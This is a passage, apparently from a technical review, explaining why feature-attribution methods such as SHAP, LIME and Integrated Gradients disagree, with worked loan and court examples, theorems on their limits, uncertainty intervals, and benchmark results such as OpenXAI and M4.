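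Explanations can also conflict because of the choice of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) shows that SHAP can give different attributions for different types of model, even when the models make the same predictions. A bank that replaced one type of model with another could therefore give applicants new reasons for the same decisions, and each set of reasons could correctly describe the model it came from.

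### Feature interactions

Gabriel Laberge, who also led the work on tampering with SHAP's background data, has studied one cause of disagreement in detail. Two features interact if the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, split a model h into parts:

h(x) = h₀ + Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

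Here h₀ is a constant, each hᵢ is the effect of one feature alone, and each hᵢⱼ is the extra effect of two features in combination. Terms for larger combinations are defined the same way.

They used this to compare SHAP with two older methods. Partial dependence sets one feature to the applicant's value and averages the model's output over other people's values for the rest. Permutation importance replaces only that feature with other people's values and measures how much the output changes.

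In the earlier loan example, income alone added 0.4 to the reference score, credit history alone added 0.1, and the two together added a further 0.2. With the reference applicant as the only background record, the three methods give:

| | Income | Credit history | The extra 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0.4 | 0.1 | Left out |
| SHAP | 0.5 | 0.2 | Split equally |
| Permutation importance | 0.6 | 0.3 | Counted in full for each |

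Without the extra 0.2, all three would give 0.4 and 0.1. Laberge and colleagues proved that the three methods agree on any model without interactions, so a disagreement between them means the model has an interaction. They conclude that people should trust these explanations only when the methods agree.

Their remedy is to explain the model separately in regions where it has few feature interactions. For example, suppose a model outputs x₀ when x₁ is at least zero and x₂ otherwise. Over the whole dataset, the methods disagree about the importance of x₁. After a split near x₁ = 0, the model copies one feature on each side, and the methods agree.

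To find such regions in a real model, the researchers grow a decision tree, which they call an FD-Tree. At each step, it splits the data at the feature and threshold that leave the smallest interactions. One way to measure these is

average over x of [ h(x) − h₀ − Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) ]²

which is the error that remains when single-feature effects alone stand in for the model. The explanation methods then use only background records from the person's own region.

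Laberge and colleagues tested this on six datasets with 60 models, all random forests or boosted trees. They noticed that disagreement falls almost automatically in a small region, because the model's predictions vary less there and all the attributions shrink. So they compared FD-Trees with random splits and with ordinary decision trees that made the predictions in each region as similar as possible. The ordinary trees produced the smallest attributions, but FD-Trees reduced disagreement more, so smaller attributions can't fully explain the reduction.

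In a model of hourly bike rentals, permutation importance ranked "working day" second among the features and SHAP ranked it fourth, while partial dependence gave it no importance. The FD-Trees all split first on this feature. The model predicted the most rentals at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so the feature mattered a great deal, but only by changing which hours were busiest.

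Using regions makes the explanation longer, because the user has to learn what the regions are and read a separate account of each. Laberge and colleagues didn't include LIME or gradient-based methods, and not every disagreement among those methods comes from interactions. The bank's point system has no interactions, yet the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients rank its two features differently.

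In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, Laberge and Ahmad extend the theory to groups of features and to more methods, including LIME and Integrated Gradients. They prove that interactions between groups cause disagreements among the explanation methods and among the measures of faithfulness that researchers use to compare them. They propose putting features that interact into the same group. In the loan example, income and credit history would form one group with an attribution of 0.7. The methods would then agree, but the applicant would no longer learn how much of the 0.7 was due to her income.

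### Features that carry information about each other

In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) add that methods also disagree because they treat related features differently. Unlike ordinary SHAP, conditional SHAP fills in missing features only from people who share the values already in place. This avoids unrealistic combinations but gives credit to features the model doesn't use.

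In the earlier example of a court with 1,000 defendants, the model classes all 400 Black defendants as risky and nobody else. In one postcode live 390 of the Black defendants and 10 defendants who are not Black. For a Black defendant who lives there, the model's output is 1 and the average output across all defendants is 0.4, so the attributions must add up to 0.6.

Ordinary SHAP gives all 0.6 to race. Under conditional SHAP, the postcode alone raises the expected output from 0.4 to 0.975, since 390 of the 400 defendants there are Black. The postcode therefore adds 0.575 if it comes before race and nothing if it comes after. The average is about 0.29, which leaves about 0.31 for race. An auditor who used conditional SHAP might conclude that the model relied on postcode almost as much as on race, although the model did not use the postcode at all. But she would also learn that the postcode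 is nearly a substitute for race, which ordinary SHAP would not reveal.

GRANITE looks for regions that reduce either source of disagreement. Herbinger and colleagues measured how much remained on the bike-rental data, with three types of model:

| Disagreement remaining | Up to 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| From interactions | 26–42% | 10–16% | 3–6% |
| From related features | 21–37% | 6–18% | 2–16% |

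These percentages also include the reduction that comes from smaller attributions in smaller regions. The method works best when the model's behaviour changes abruptly, as it does between working days and weekends. If effects change gradually, the explanation may need too many regions for anyone to follow. The researchers define disagreement as a difference in how methods treat interactions or missing features, so they leave out conflicts such as the one over the bank's point system.

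Methods can also agree about some features of a model and conflict about others. *XALIGN* (2026) compares LIME, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models made of decision trees, across ranges of each feature's values. On German Credit, the three methods gave similar results for the loan's duration, its amount and the applicant's checking account. Elsewhere they sometimes disagreed about the size or even the direction of an effect. *XALIGN* suggests that this may happen where features interact, where there are few records, or where the model's decision boundary is far from straight.

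### Combining the explanations

Other researchers combine conflicting explanations into one. Pirie's *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI* proposes AGREE, which gives more weight to more robust explanations. *WISCA* (2025) rescales the attributions so that methods that explain single predictions and methods that summarize a whole model contribute equally. It also gives an attribution less weight as uncertainty rises, and no weight when uncertainty is greatest.

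A combined explanation can be harder to manipulate, but it may not answer any clear question. In the bank example, the plain gradient assigns 20% of the importance to income and 80% to years in the job, while Integrated Gradients assigns 75% and 25%. The average, 47.5% and 52.5%, wrongly suggests that the two features are about equally important, when they are unequal both in their effect on the applicant's next point and in their share of her present score. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* objects that methods for combining explanations assume consensus is always desirable and achievable. It proposes instead selecting models whose explanations are stable under several methods before deployment.

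*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) goes further and changes the model, adding a term to the training objective that rewards similar explanations from different methods, with a weight the developer chooses. Laberge and colleagues point out that such training tends to make the model more linear in its features, which fits their theory because a linear model has no interactions. But if developers can train a model to produce agreement, agreement becomes weaker evidence for an auditor, particularly if the developer has something to hide.

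Krishna and colleagues recommend deciding what an explanation is for, then choosing the method that best serves that purpose. The bank's applicant, who needs ten more points, can use the plain gradient to plan her next step. If the bank has to state why it rejected her, it could use Integrated Gradients with a typical successful applicant as the baseline. If the successful applicant earns $80,000 and, like her, has been in the same job for five years, the method attributes the whole ten-point shortfall to income.

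## Why the methods disagree: explanations as local approximations

A data scientist has to know what an explanation method computes before matching it to a purpose. The inventors of the popular methods described them very differently: LIME as fitting a line, SHAP as dividing up earnings, and SmoothGrad as cleaning up speckled pictures. Two papers from the Harvard group showed that these methods perform much the same calculation and disagree because of a few choices within it.

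### LIME and SmoothGrad with the same noise

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) compared SmoothGrad with C-LIME, a simplified LIME for continuous features. C-LIME draws altered copies of the applicant's record from a normal distribution centred on that record, and fits an ordinary linear regression to the model's outputs. It doesn't weight the copies by proximity, because most of them already lie close to the original. It also has no limit on the number of features, and doesn't sort numbers into brackets as LIME's standard software does.

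SmoothGrad averages the model's gradients over similar copies. The researchers proved that if both methods use the same normal distribution, with covariance matrix Σ, they converge to the same explanation as the number of copies grows:

Σ⁻¹ · cov(a, f(a))

Here a is a random copy, f(a) is the model's output for it, and cov(a, f(a)) lists the covariance of each feature with the output. For C-LIME, the formula is the usual least-squares solution. For SmoothGrad, it follows from Stein's lemma, by which the covariance equals Σ times the average gradient when a is normally distributed. SmoothGrad requires access to the model's gradients, but an auditor who can only query the model can still estimate its smoothed gradient with C-LIME, which uses only outputs.

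The proof requires continuous features, so it doesn't cover categorical ones such as race or sex, or LIME in its standard form. The researchers also dropped categorical features from their test data.

Agarwal and colleagues also proved that similar applicants receive similar explanations. They state that if the gradient's length never exceeds M and the noise has standard deviation σ, the explanations of two records differ by at most M/(2σ) times the distance between the records. More noise therefore makes explanations more stable. But the constant appears to be too small. For f(x) = |x|, the slope is always −1 or 1, so M = 1, and the explanation near zero changes at a rate of about 0.8/σ, which exceeds the stated limit of 0.5/σ. A limit of M/σ would be safe, and more noise would still make explanations more stable.

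These results describe the average over infinitely many copies. For a finite number, the researchers proved that the number of copies SmoothGrad needs grows with the logarithm of the number of features d, while their limit for C-LIME grows with d · ln d. Far fewer copies than these were enough in tests on small neural networks trained on Polish bankruptcy records and online shopping sessions, where the two methods gave nearly identical explanations with about 100 copies.

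### One formula for eight methods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extended this to eight methods. Each one looks for a simple model that imitates the black box f near the applicant's record x₀. From a class G of simple models, it picks the g that minimises

average over ξ of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)

where ξ is a random change to the record and ℓ is the loss, a measure of how badly g imitates f on the changed record. The distribution of ξ defines the neighbourhood. The researchers accept a loss as valid only if its average is zero exactly when f and g agree throughout the neighbourhood.

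In all eight methods, G is the class of linear models, and the weights of the chosen model are the explanation. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and in whether g has to match the black box's outputs or its slopes. In the table, zero is the baseline value of a feature.

| Method | How it changes the record | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Adds normal noise that shrinks towards nothing | Slopes |
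| SmoothGrad | Adds normal noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME | Adds normal noise | Outputs |
| Integrated Gradients | Multiplies the whole record by a random number from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient × Input | Multiplies the whole record by a number very close to 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Sets random features to zero, with more weight on copies near the original | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Sets random features to zero, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
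| Occlusion | Sets one feature at a time to zero | The change in output |

Several popular methods for images don't fit the formula. Guided backpropagation, for example, produces maps that hardly depend on the model. DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function, so it can't be approximating that function.

Han and colleagues checked their proofs by explaining predictions for 100 records with both standard software and their own formula. The results closely matched. For a neural network that predicted countries' life expectancy, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad formed one cluster of similar explanations, and LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input formed another. Krishna and colleagues had found a similar split between the gradient-based methods on COMPAS.

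### Three slopes for one applicant

The methods can disagree even on a model with a single bend. Suppose a lender gives one point for every $10,000 of income above a threshold and no points for income below it. If x is the applicant's income minus the threshold, in units of $10,000, then the score is f(x) = max(0, x). An applicant who earns $1,000 less than the threshold is at x = −0.1.

- The plain gradient is 0, because a tiny raise would earn her no points.
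- SmoothGrad with standard normal noise gives about 0.46. The noise moves her income by $10,000 or so in either direction, the slope is 1 for copies above the threshold and 0 for the others, and 46% of the copies land above it. C-LIME converges to the same number.
- The average slope on the path from a baseline of 1 to her own position is about 0.91. The path is 1.1 units long, and the slope is 1 for the first whole unit.

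Integrated Gradients then multiplies 0.91 by the distance travelled, −1.1, and reports −1, because she has one point fewer than the person at the baseline. All three numbers are correct. The first is for a tiny raise, the second for an uncertain change of about $10,000, and the third for a comparison with someone who earns $11,000 more. But if the lender tells her only that income has an importance of 0, she may conclude that a raise can't help her, when a raise of $11,000 would earn her a point.

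### The no free lunch theorem

Han and colleagues proved that no explanation can be good in every neighbourhood unless the model is itself simple. They begin with the worst error of the best simple model:

d(f, G) = min over g of [ max over x of ℓ(f, g, x) ]

The theorem states that for any explanation whose loss is at most ε throughout its own neighbourhood, the same record always has another neighbourhood in which the explanation's largest loss is at least d(f, G). This holds for any type of model, any class G and any first neighbourhood, as long as the loss is valid.

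The proof starts from the record, anywhere in the data space, on which the explanation is most wrong. The new neighbourhood is the set of points on a straight line from the applicant to that record. The explanation's largest loss in this neighbourhood is therefore its largest loss anywhere. That loss is at least d(f, G), because d(f, G) is the lowest worst-case loss of any simple model.

In the lender's model, suppose x ranges from −1 to 1 and the loss is the absolute error. The best line is x/2 + 1/4, which is off by 0.25 at −1, 0 and 1, so d(f, G) is 0.25. The plain gradient at the applicant's record corresponds to the flat line g = 0, which matches the model for everyone below the threshold but is off by 1 at x = 1.

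The theorem is modest, since it essentially means that a straight line can't follow a bend everywhere. The second neighbourhood may include records that nobody cares about, and the explanation may do badly on only a few of them. Anyone who can say which neighbourhood matters can still get a very good explanation for it, but it makes no sense to ask for the best explanation without naming a neighbourhood.

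This also affects experiments that compare methods. Han and colleagues altered the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction changed, since altering unimportant features should make little difference. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. The methods did well when the test altered records in the same way that they did, so the choice of alteration largely determines which method does best.

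### A rule for choosing

The paper's rule for choosing a method is that when the black box itself belongs to the simple class, the method should be able to return it exactly. For a linear model with continuous features, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the model's weights, and the other five methods return each weight multiplied by the applicant's value for that feature. Han and colleagues confirmed most of this with a linear regression on the life-expectancy data, though they left C-LIME out.

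They recommend the first three methods for continuous features, and LIME, KernelSHAP or Occlusion for yes-or-no features. For features with several separate values, they recommend designing a new method. Switching a feature on and off can miss how the model behaves between those two settings. For example, if the model is sin(πx) and the applicant's value is 1, the output is zero both at her value and at the baseline of zero, so approximations made this way don't show the wave.

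This rule only partly settles which method to use. For the bank's point system, Integrated Gradients fails the test because it returns 30 and 10 instead of the weights, 0.5 and 2. But anyone who knows that the applicant earns $60,000 can divide 30 by 60 to recover the 0.5. Han and colleagues point out that a small change to the loss would let Integrated Gradients pass. Among the methods that pass, the user still has to choose the neighbourhood, which the paper says depends on the context.

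### What an attribution can't reveal about the model

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are not guaranteed to be reliable even near the applicant's own record, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, as both of these are. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction at the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

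The researchers imagine a user who has to decide between two claims about the model, for instance that the score rises with income near the applicant's present income, or that it falls. The user sees only the attribution. Specificity is the chance of accepting the first claim when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true, both for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

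specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit.

The lender's model shows why. It has one feature, so completeness alone fixes the attribution at f(−0.1) − f(1) = 0 − 1 = −1. Suppose a second model also gives 0 at −0.1 and 1 at 1, but its score falls as income rises past −0.1 and recovers only later. Its attribution is the same, although a small raise would lower the applicant's score. Linearity extends this construction to models with many features.

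The theorem assumes that the possible models include ones with such bends, as neural networks do, and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood. It also assumes that features take more than a few values, so it doesn't directly cover yes-or-no features. Because the theorem concerns the worst case, the methods might do better on the models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test, both at finding which direction a feature should move and at finding which features mattered. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images.

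The no free lunch theorem applies to every method in the group's framework, but the failure it guarantees may occur far from the applicant. Bilodeau's theorem covers only complete and linear methods, but the failure occurs in the region the user cares about. It does not cover the plain gradient, which Bilodeau and colleagues proved reliable for sufficiently small changes.

They suggest stating the question precisely and querying the model until the answer is clear. For example, suppose an auditor wants to know whether changes of up to 5% in ten pixels can move a model's output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 queries will detect such an effect more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features the auditor varies together. Direct queries would also fail against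 the classifier that Slack and colleagues built, which gives harmless answers to altered records.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, extended the negative results to gradients and counterfactual explanations. They start with all the models that could have produced the applicant's prediction and discard those that would have given a different explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex, by a standard measure of how well the models in a set can fit random noise. If the model could be any differentiable function, a gradient is not informative, because a function's slope at one point barely limits its values elsewhere. SHAP values are not informative about decision trees of unlimited depth.

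This definition is demanding, since a gradient that fails it still gives the correct slope at the applicant's record. But Günther and colleagues also proved that explanations become informative if the developer guarantees something else, such as a limit on how fast the output can change or on the depth of the tree. Another way is to guarantee that the explanation holds throughout a region around the applicant. They find it hard to imagine that present methods would satisfy Article 86 of the EU AI Act without such additions.

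Simplicity alone may not be enough either, since *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that attributions to single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes giving attributions to groups of features instead, much as Laberge and Ahmad did for features that interact.

### Rudin's case for models that people can read

If reliable explanations require a simple model, a lender or court could use a simple model from the start. Rudin (2018) argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, before any of these theorems. She wrote that a perfectly faithful explanation would be equal to the black box, so people could use it instead. If an imperfect explanation is wrong about one case in ten, nobody can tell whether it is wrong about a given defendant.

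In the group's framework, the models that people can read are those in G. If f is one of them, d(f, G) is zero, the no free lunch theorem does not apply, and a single explanation is correct in every neighbourhood. The guarantee that a method will recover the model therefore covers only models that people could read without it, unless the owner keeps a simple formula secret. Rudin also counts secret formulas as black boxes, and C-LIME could recover a linear one from queries alone.

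Her argument works best against explanations that claim to describe a whole model. A local explanation can be exactly right within its neighbourhood, as the slope of 0 is for everyone below the lender's threshold. But the reader has to know where the neighbourhood ends, and a list of attributions doesn't include that. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* defines interpretability as how far a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone, while an attribution only divides up one prediction.

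Rudin's main example is the commercial COMPAS software. ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that this model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. If so, ProPublica made the reverse of the mistake in the postcode example, where an explanation left out race although the model used it.

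She also reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of those inputs, nearly three in four COMPAS forms will contain an error. In her view, such software stays in use partly because companies can charge for a secret formula but not for three rules that anyone can copy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her proposal to ban black boxes from decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless the deployer proves that no readable model is about as accurate.

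The usual objection to readable models is that they make more mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues say this is why people are interested in post-hoc explanations. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for tabular data with meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from understanding the results and correcting the data.

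The Harvard group's own experiments give Rudin some support. On the life-expectancy data, the neural networks that Han and colleagues trained had a typical error only 8% to 9% smaller than that of a linear regression. Whether that improvement justifies giving up a readable model depends on the decision being made. The case for black boxes is much stronger for images. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought large gains there, but she thinks researchers can build some interpretability into those networks too.

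### Changing the model so that its explanation can be checked

In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) keep the neural network but retrain it so that erasing unimportant parts of an image no longer changes the network's answer. An ordinary network may change its answer when an attribution method paints over the sky in a photograph of a camel, even though it didn't need the sky to recognize the camel, because the altered image is unrealistic.

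An explanation here is a mask m, which has a 1 for every pixel to keep and a 0 for every pixel to erase. The method looks for the mask with the fewest 1s such that

average over q of | f(m·x + (1 − m)·q) − f(x) | ≤ ε

where q is the replacement for the erased pixels, such as a uniform colour. The researchers call the pixels that carry information about the correct label the signal, and everything else the distractor. They proved that the mask recovers the signal if the network is robust to this kind of erasure and predicts as well as the data allow, and if the signal contains nothing redundant. The signal includes any background that happens to go with the label, so the snow in the wolf pictures would count.

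Their procedure, DiET, starts with a copy of the black box and masks that keep every pixel. It then repeats three steps:

1. It shrinks the masks as far as possible without changing the copy's outputs much.
2. It rounds each mask to zeros and ones.
3. It retrains the copy to give the same output for masked and full pictures while staying close to the original network's outputs.

The researchers tested DiET on two sets of images with known signals. One set showed a large digit among smaller digits and noise. The other contained chest x-rays, with a barely visible patch of noise added to every healthy one. When the researchers moved the patches to the pneumonia x-rays, the original network's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, which showed that it used only the patch. They scored each explanation by its overlap with the true signal, where 1 is a perfect match.

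| Method | Digits | Chest x-rays |
|---|---|---|
| DiET | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| FullGrad | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Plain gradient | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The retrained networks made the same predictions as the originals on at least 99.5% of the full pictures. DiET also kept working when Bhalla and colleagues trained networks to have meaningless gradients, which ruined the explanations from gradient-based methods.

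However, DiET explains the retrained network. As with the postcode rule, close agreement between the two networks doesn't prove that the original relied on the pixels in the mask. The x-ray test avoids this doubt because the researchers knew what the original used. In ordinary use, the owner could remove the doubt by replacing the original with the retrained network. The procedure also needs the original network and all its training data, which an outside auditor rarely has. And the mask shows which pixels matter but not how the network uses them.

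## Error bars and benchmarks for explanations

Bhalla and colleagues could evaluate DiET because they knew which pixels carried the signal. An auditor who runs LIME on a lender's model can't check the explanations this way. To help auditors, the Harvard group added margins of error to the attributions of LIME and KernelSHAP and built a benchmark that scores explanation methods on the same models and data.

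### Intervals for LIME and KernelSHAP

LIME and KernelSHAP use random samples, so two runs on the same person can give different attributions. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) gives a COMPAS example in which LIME's explanation from 100 altered copies of a defendant's record contradicted its explanation from 2,000. LIME reports a single number for each feature, so a reader who saw only one of these explanations would have had no warning that another run could contradict it.

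The researchers' own versions, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, fit the same linear model but treat its coefficients as uncertain estimates. They assume that the black box's output for a copy z is

f(z) = φ·z + ε, where ε has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²/π(x, z)

Here φ contains the attributions, ε is the error of the linear model, and π(x, z) is the weight that LIME or KernelSHAP gives the copy. A copy with a low weight may have a larger error, so it has less influence on the fit. The calculation updates a vague prior on φ and σ² with the model's outputs. This gives a range of plausible attributions for each feature, centred on the one that LIME or KernelSHAP would have given for the same copies. A 95% credible interval contains the attribution with 95% probability if the assumptions hold. If the intervals for race and age overlap a lot, the auditor knows she can't yet say which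 matters more.

She can also estimate how many more copies she needs:

G = 4s² / [ π̄ · (W/1.96)² ] − S

S is the number of copies so far, s² is the average weighted squared error of the linear model on them, and π̄ is their average weight. W is the margin she will accept on either side of the estimate. (The paper calls W the width of the interval, but the formula fits half the width.) The 4 comes from assuming that each feature is equally likely to be present or absent, which gives it a variance of 1/4. With S = 200, s² = 0.02 and π̄ = 0.5, a margin of 0.02 requires about 1,340 additional copies and a margin of 0.01 requires about 5,950, because halving the margin quadruples the total number of copies needed.

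Slack and colleagues tested the formula on images of the handwritten digit 4, and the intervals were close to the requested size. The number of copies needed varied from 200 to 20,000, depending on the image and the margin, so a fixed default will be too small for some images and larger than necessary for others. They also proposed focused sampling, which gives priority to copies for which the linear model's prediction of the black box's output is least certain. On photographs of French bulldogs, explanations stabilized after a couple of hundred queries with focused sampling and more than 1,000 with random sampling.

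The researchers tested the intervals by computing them from 100 copies and checking how often they contained the attribution that the same method gave with 10,000 copies, which should ideally be 95% of the time. Across 13 sets of tabular records and images, BayesLIME's intervals contained it 91.4% to 97.2% of the time, and BayesSHAP's contained it 87.9% to 98.4% of the time. BayesSHAP's lowest rate was on COMPAS.

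The researchers also measured stability as the largest change in the explanation relative to a small change in the input. The Bayesian versions were 53% more stable on average than LIME and KernelSHAP, although BayesSHAP showed no significant improvement on German Credit. The gain probably came from focused sampling, which the researchers used only for the Bayesian versions. The intervals can't explain it, since they don't change the central estimate.

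### Precise estimates of the wrong quantity

In the coverage test, the "true" attributions were LIME's and KernelSHAP's own results with more copies. The test therefore shows that 100 copies can predict fairly well what 10,000 would give, but not that either explanation is faithful. In the example of the lender that gives points only for income above a threshold, a tiny raise would earn no points for the applicant $1,000 below it. C-LIME still converges to a slope of 0.46 for her, and more copies would only narrow the interval around that value.

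BayesLIME and BayesSHAP also estimate the size of the error ε, which shows how well a straight line fits the model's outputs near the applicant. This estimate would reveal the bend in the lender's scoring, but not the two-rule classifier from the group's attack on LIME. The harmless rule is easy to fit, so the auditor could get a very narrow interval around zero for race. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that both methods are probably vulnerable to this attack if they use LIME's and SHAP's usual copies.

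### How OpenXAI scores explanations

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) is free software for comparing explanation methods, with datasets, trained models and scoring code. It covers LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods, and includes random attributions as a baseline. It has seven real tabular datasets and one artificial one, each with a logistic regression and a small neural network.

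For a logistic regression, OpenXAI treats the model's coefficients as the correct explanation. It compares each method's attributions with those coefficients using the six measures that Krishna and colleagues devised for the disagreement problem.

Researchers sometimes take the correct explanation from the data instead, but a model may not use the features that determine the labels. If the labels depend only on features A and B, but C and D are closely correlated with them, a model can be very accurate while using C and D. An explanation that correctly named C and D would then score badly on a test based on the data. OpenXAI's artificial dataset avoids this by keeping the features independent and sorting the records into well-separated clusters, each with its own relevant features. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the most accurate model for such data must use the relevant features.

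Where no correct explanation is available, OpenXAI adds a little random noise to some of the features and measures

average over x′ of | f(x) − f(x′) |

where x′ is the altered record. If the noise goes into the k features that the explanation ranked highest, the result is called PGI (prediction gap on important features), and a larger gap is better. If it goes into all the others, the result is PGU (prediction gap on unimportant features), and a smaller gap is better. OpenXAI repeats this for every k and combines the results.

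In the bank's point system (half a point per $1,000 of income, two per year in the job), suppose the noise has a standard deviation of $1,000 for income and one year for time in the job. Adding noise to income then changes an applicant's score by 0.4 points on average, and adding it to time in the job changes the score by 1.6. With k = 1, an explanation that ranks time in the job first has a PGI of 1.6 and a PGU of 0.4, and one that ranks income first has a PGI of 0.4 and a PGU of 1.6.

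Agarwal and colleagues scored explanations for up to 1,000 test records per dataset. For a logistic regression on home-equity credit data, they found:

| Method | Top features shared with the coefficients | Rank correlation with the coefficients | PGI (higher is better) | PGU (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.076 | 0.073 |
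| LIME | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.076 | 0.073 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.046 | 0.096 |
| SHAP | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.045 | 0.096 |
| Random attributions | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.039 | 0.098 |

SHAP hardly beat random attributions on three of these four measures, but this result depends on OpenXAI's definition of a correct explanation. For a linear model, SHAP and Integrated Gradients normally multiply each coefficient by the difference between the applicant's value for that feature and the baseline value. SHAP would probably have ranked much higher if the benchmark had treated these products as correct. Integrated Gradients got a perfect score, which suggests that the software left out the multiplication.

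The measures can also conflict when the correct explanation is known. On census data, LIME had a slightly better PGI than the plain gradient, 0.126 against 0.124, although LIME matched the coefficients less well.

### Stability scores and the overall result

OpenXAI measures stability by comparing the explanation e of a record x with the explanation e′ of a nearby record x′ that gets the same prediction. The simplest of its three stability measures is

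max over x′ of [ (‖e − e′‖ / ‖e‖) / (‖x − x′‖ / ‖x‖) ]

which is the largest proportional change in the explanation relative to the proportional change in the record. The other two divide by the change in the model's output or in its internal activations instead.

For logistic regression, the average logarithm of this measure was 1.95 for Integrated Gradients, 3.16 for the plain gradient and 3.37 for Gradient × Input, where lower is better. LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and random attributions all scored between about 10 and 15. SmoothGrad did this poorly even though it matched the coefficients almost perfectly and the group had proved that adding noise makes its explanations more stable. The proof applies to the average over infinitely many noisy copies. With a limited sample, two almost identical records get slightly different explanations by chance, and dividing that difference by the tiny distance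 between the records gives a very large number.

Stability alone is weak evidence of quality, since a method that gave every applicant the same explanation would be perfectly stable. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) also objects to choosing inputs for comparison by how similar they look, because the model may treat them differently. It proposes comparing explanations for inputs that the model gives similar outputs.

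No method did best in every comparison. Integrated Gradients came closest for logistic regression, where it had the best stability and matched the coefficients perfectly. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME had the best average PGI across all datasets and both types of model.

### Worse explanations for some groups

OpenXAI also averages each score separately for groups such as men and women, and treats a large gap as evidence of unfairness. The idea comes from *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022), which Lakkaraju co-wrote. The paper describes a diagnostic model that relies on irrelevant features such as the hospital's name. If the explanations reveal this for men but not for women, doctors will learn to distrust the model's mistakes about men but continue to follow its mistakes about women.

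The researchers tested six explanation methods on German Credit, COMPAS and a student performance dataset. They compared men with women on two of the datasets and racial groups on COMPAS. Of 162 combinations of dataset, model, method and measure, 30 (18.5%) showed a statistically significant difference between the groups, whereas chance alone would produce about eight. Integrated Gradients showed a difference in 33% of its combinations and SHAP in 30%, compared with 11% for LIME and SmoothGrad. When they measured faithfulness by adding noise to unimportant features, seven of the 11 significant differences involved neural networks, which fits the idea that linear explanations do worse on complicated models.

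The evidence is weaker than it appears from these figures. Each test compared five averages per group, taken from five random splits of the same data, so the averages were not independent. Eleven of the 30 differences were in the number of features an explanation listed. Dai and colleagues say such a difference is not necessarily a fault, because the model may use more features for one group. The model can also cause a gap in the noise test. If its output changes more steeply for women, noise in the unimportant features will move their predictions further, even if the explanations are equally good.

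### Measures that rank the methods differently

*M4*, a benchmark for images and text by Li, Du and colleagues (2023), mostly at Baidu, gives further evidence that the choice of measure matters. The researchers scored explanations of a standard image classifier in several ways. They deleted pixels in order of importance and recorded how far the network's confidence fell, then compared this with deleting the least important pixels first. They also calculated infidelity, the squared error from using the attributions to predict the effect of random changes. Finally, they retrained the network on pictures with painted patches that determined the label, and checked whether the explanations highlighted the patches.

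| Method | Confidence lost, most important pixels first | Advantage over least important first | Infidelity (lower is better) | Match with the patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 2.496 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 | 2.373 | 0.999 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 2.323 | 0.998 |
| Random pixels | 0.599 | 0.008 | 3.015 | 0.078 |

Each of the three methods ranked first on at least one measure. Across all the models and methods in the benchmark, the first measure's correlations with the others ranged from only −0.06 to 0.31. Li and colleagues noticed that LIME did well on text partly because its calculation resembles two of the tests. Han and colleagues had found something similar when they varied how a test alters the input.

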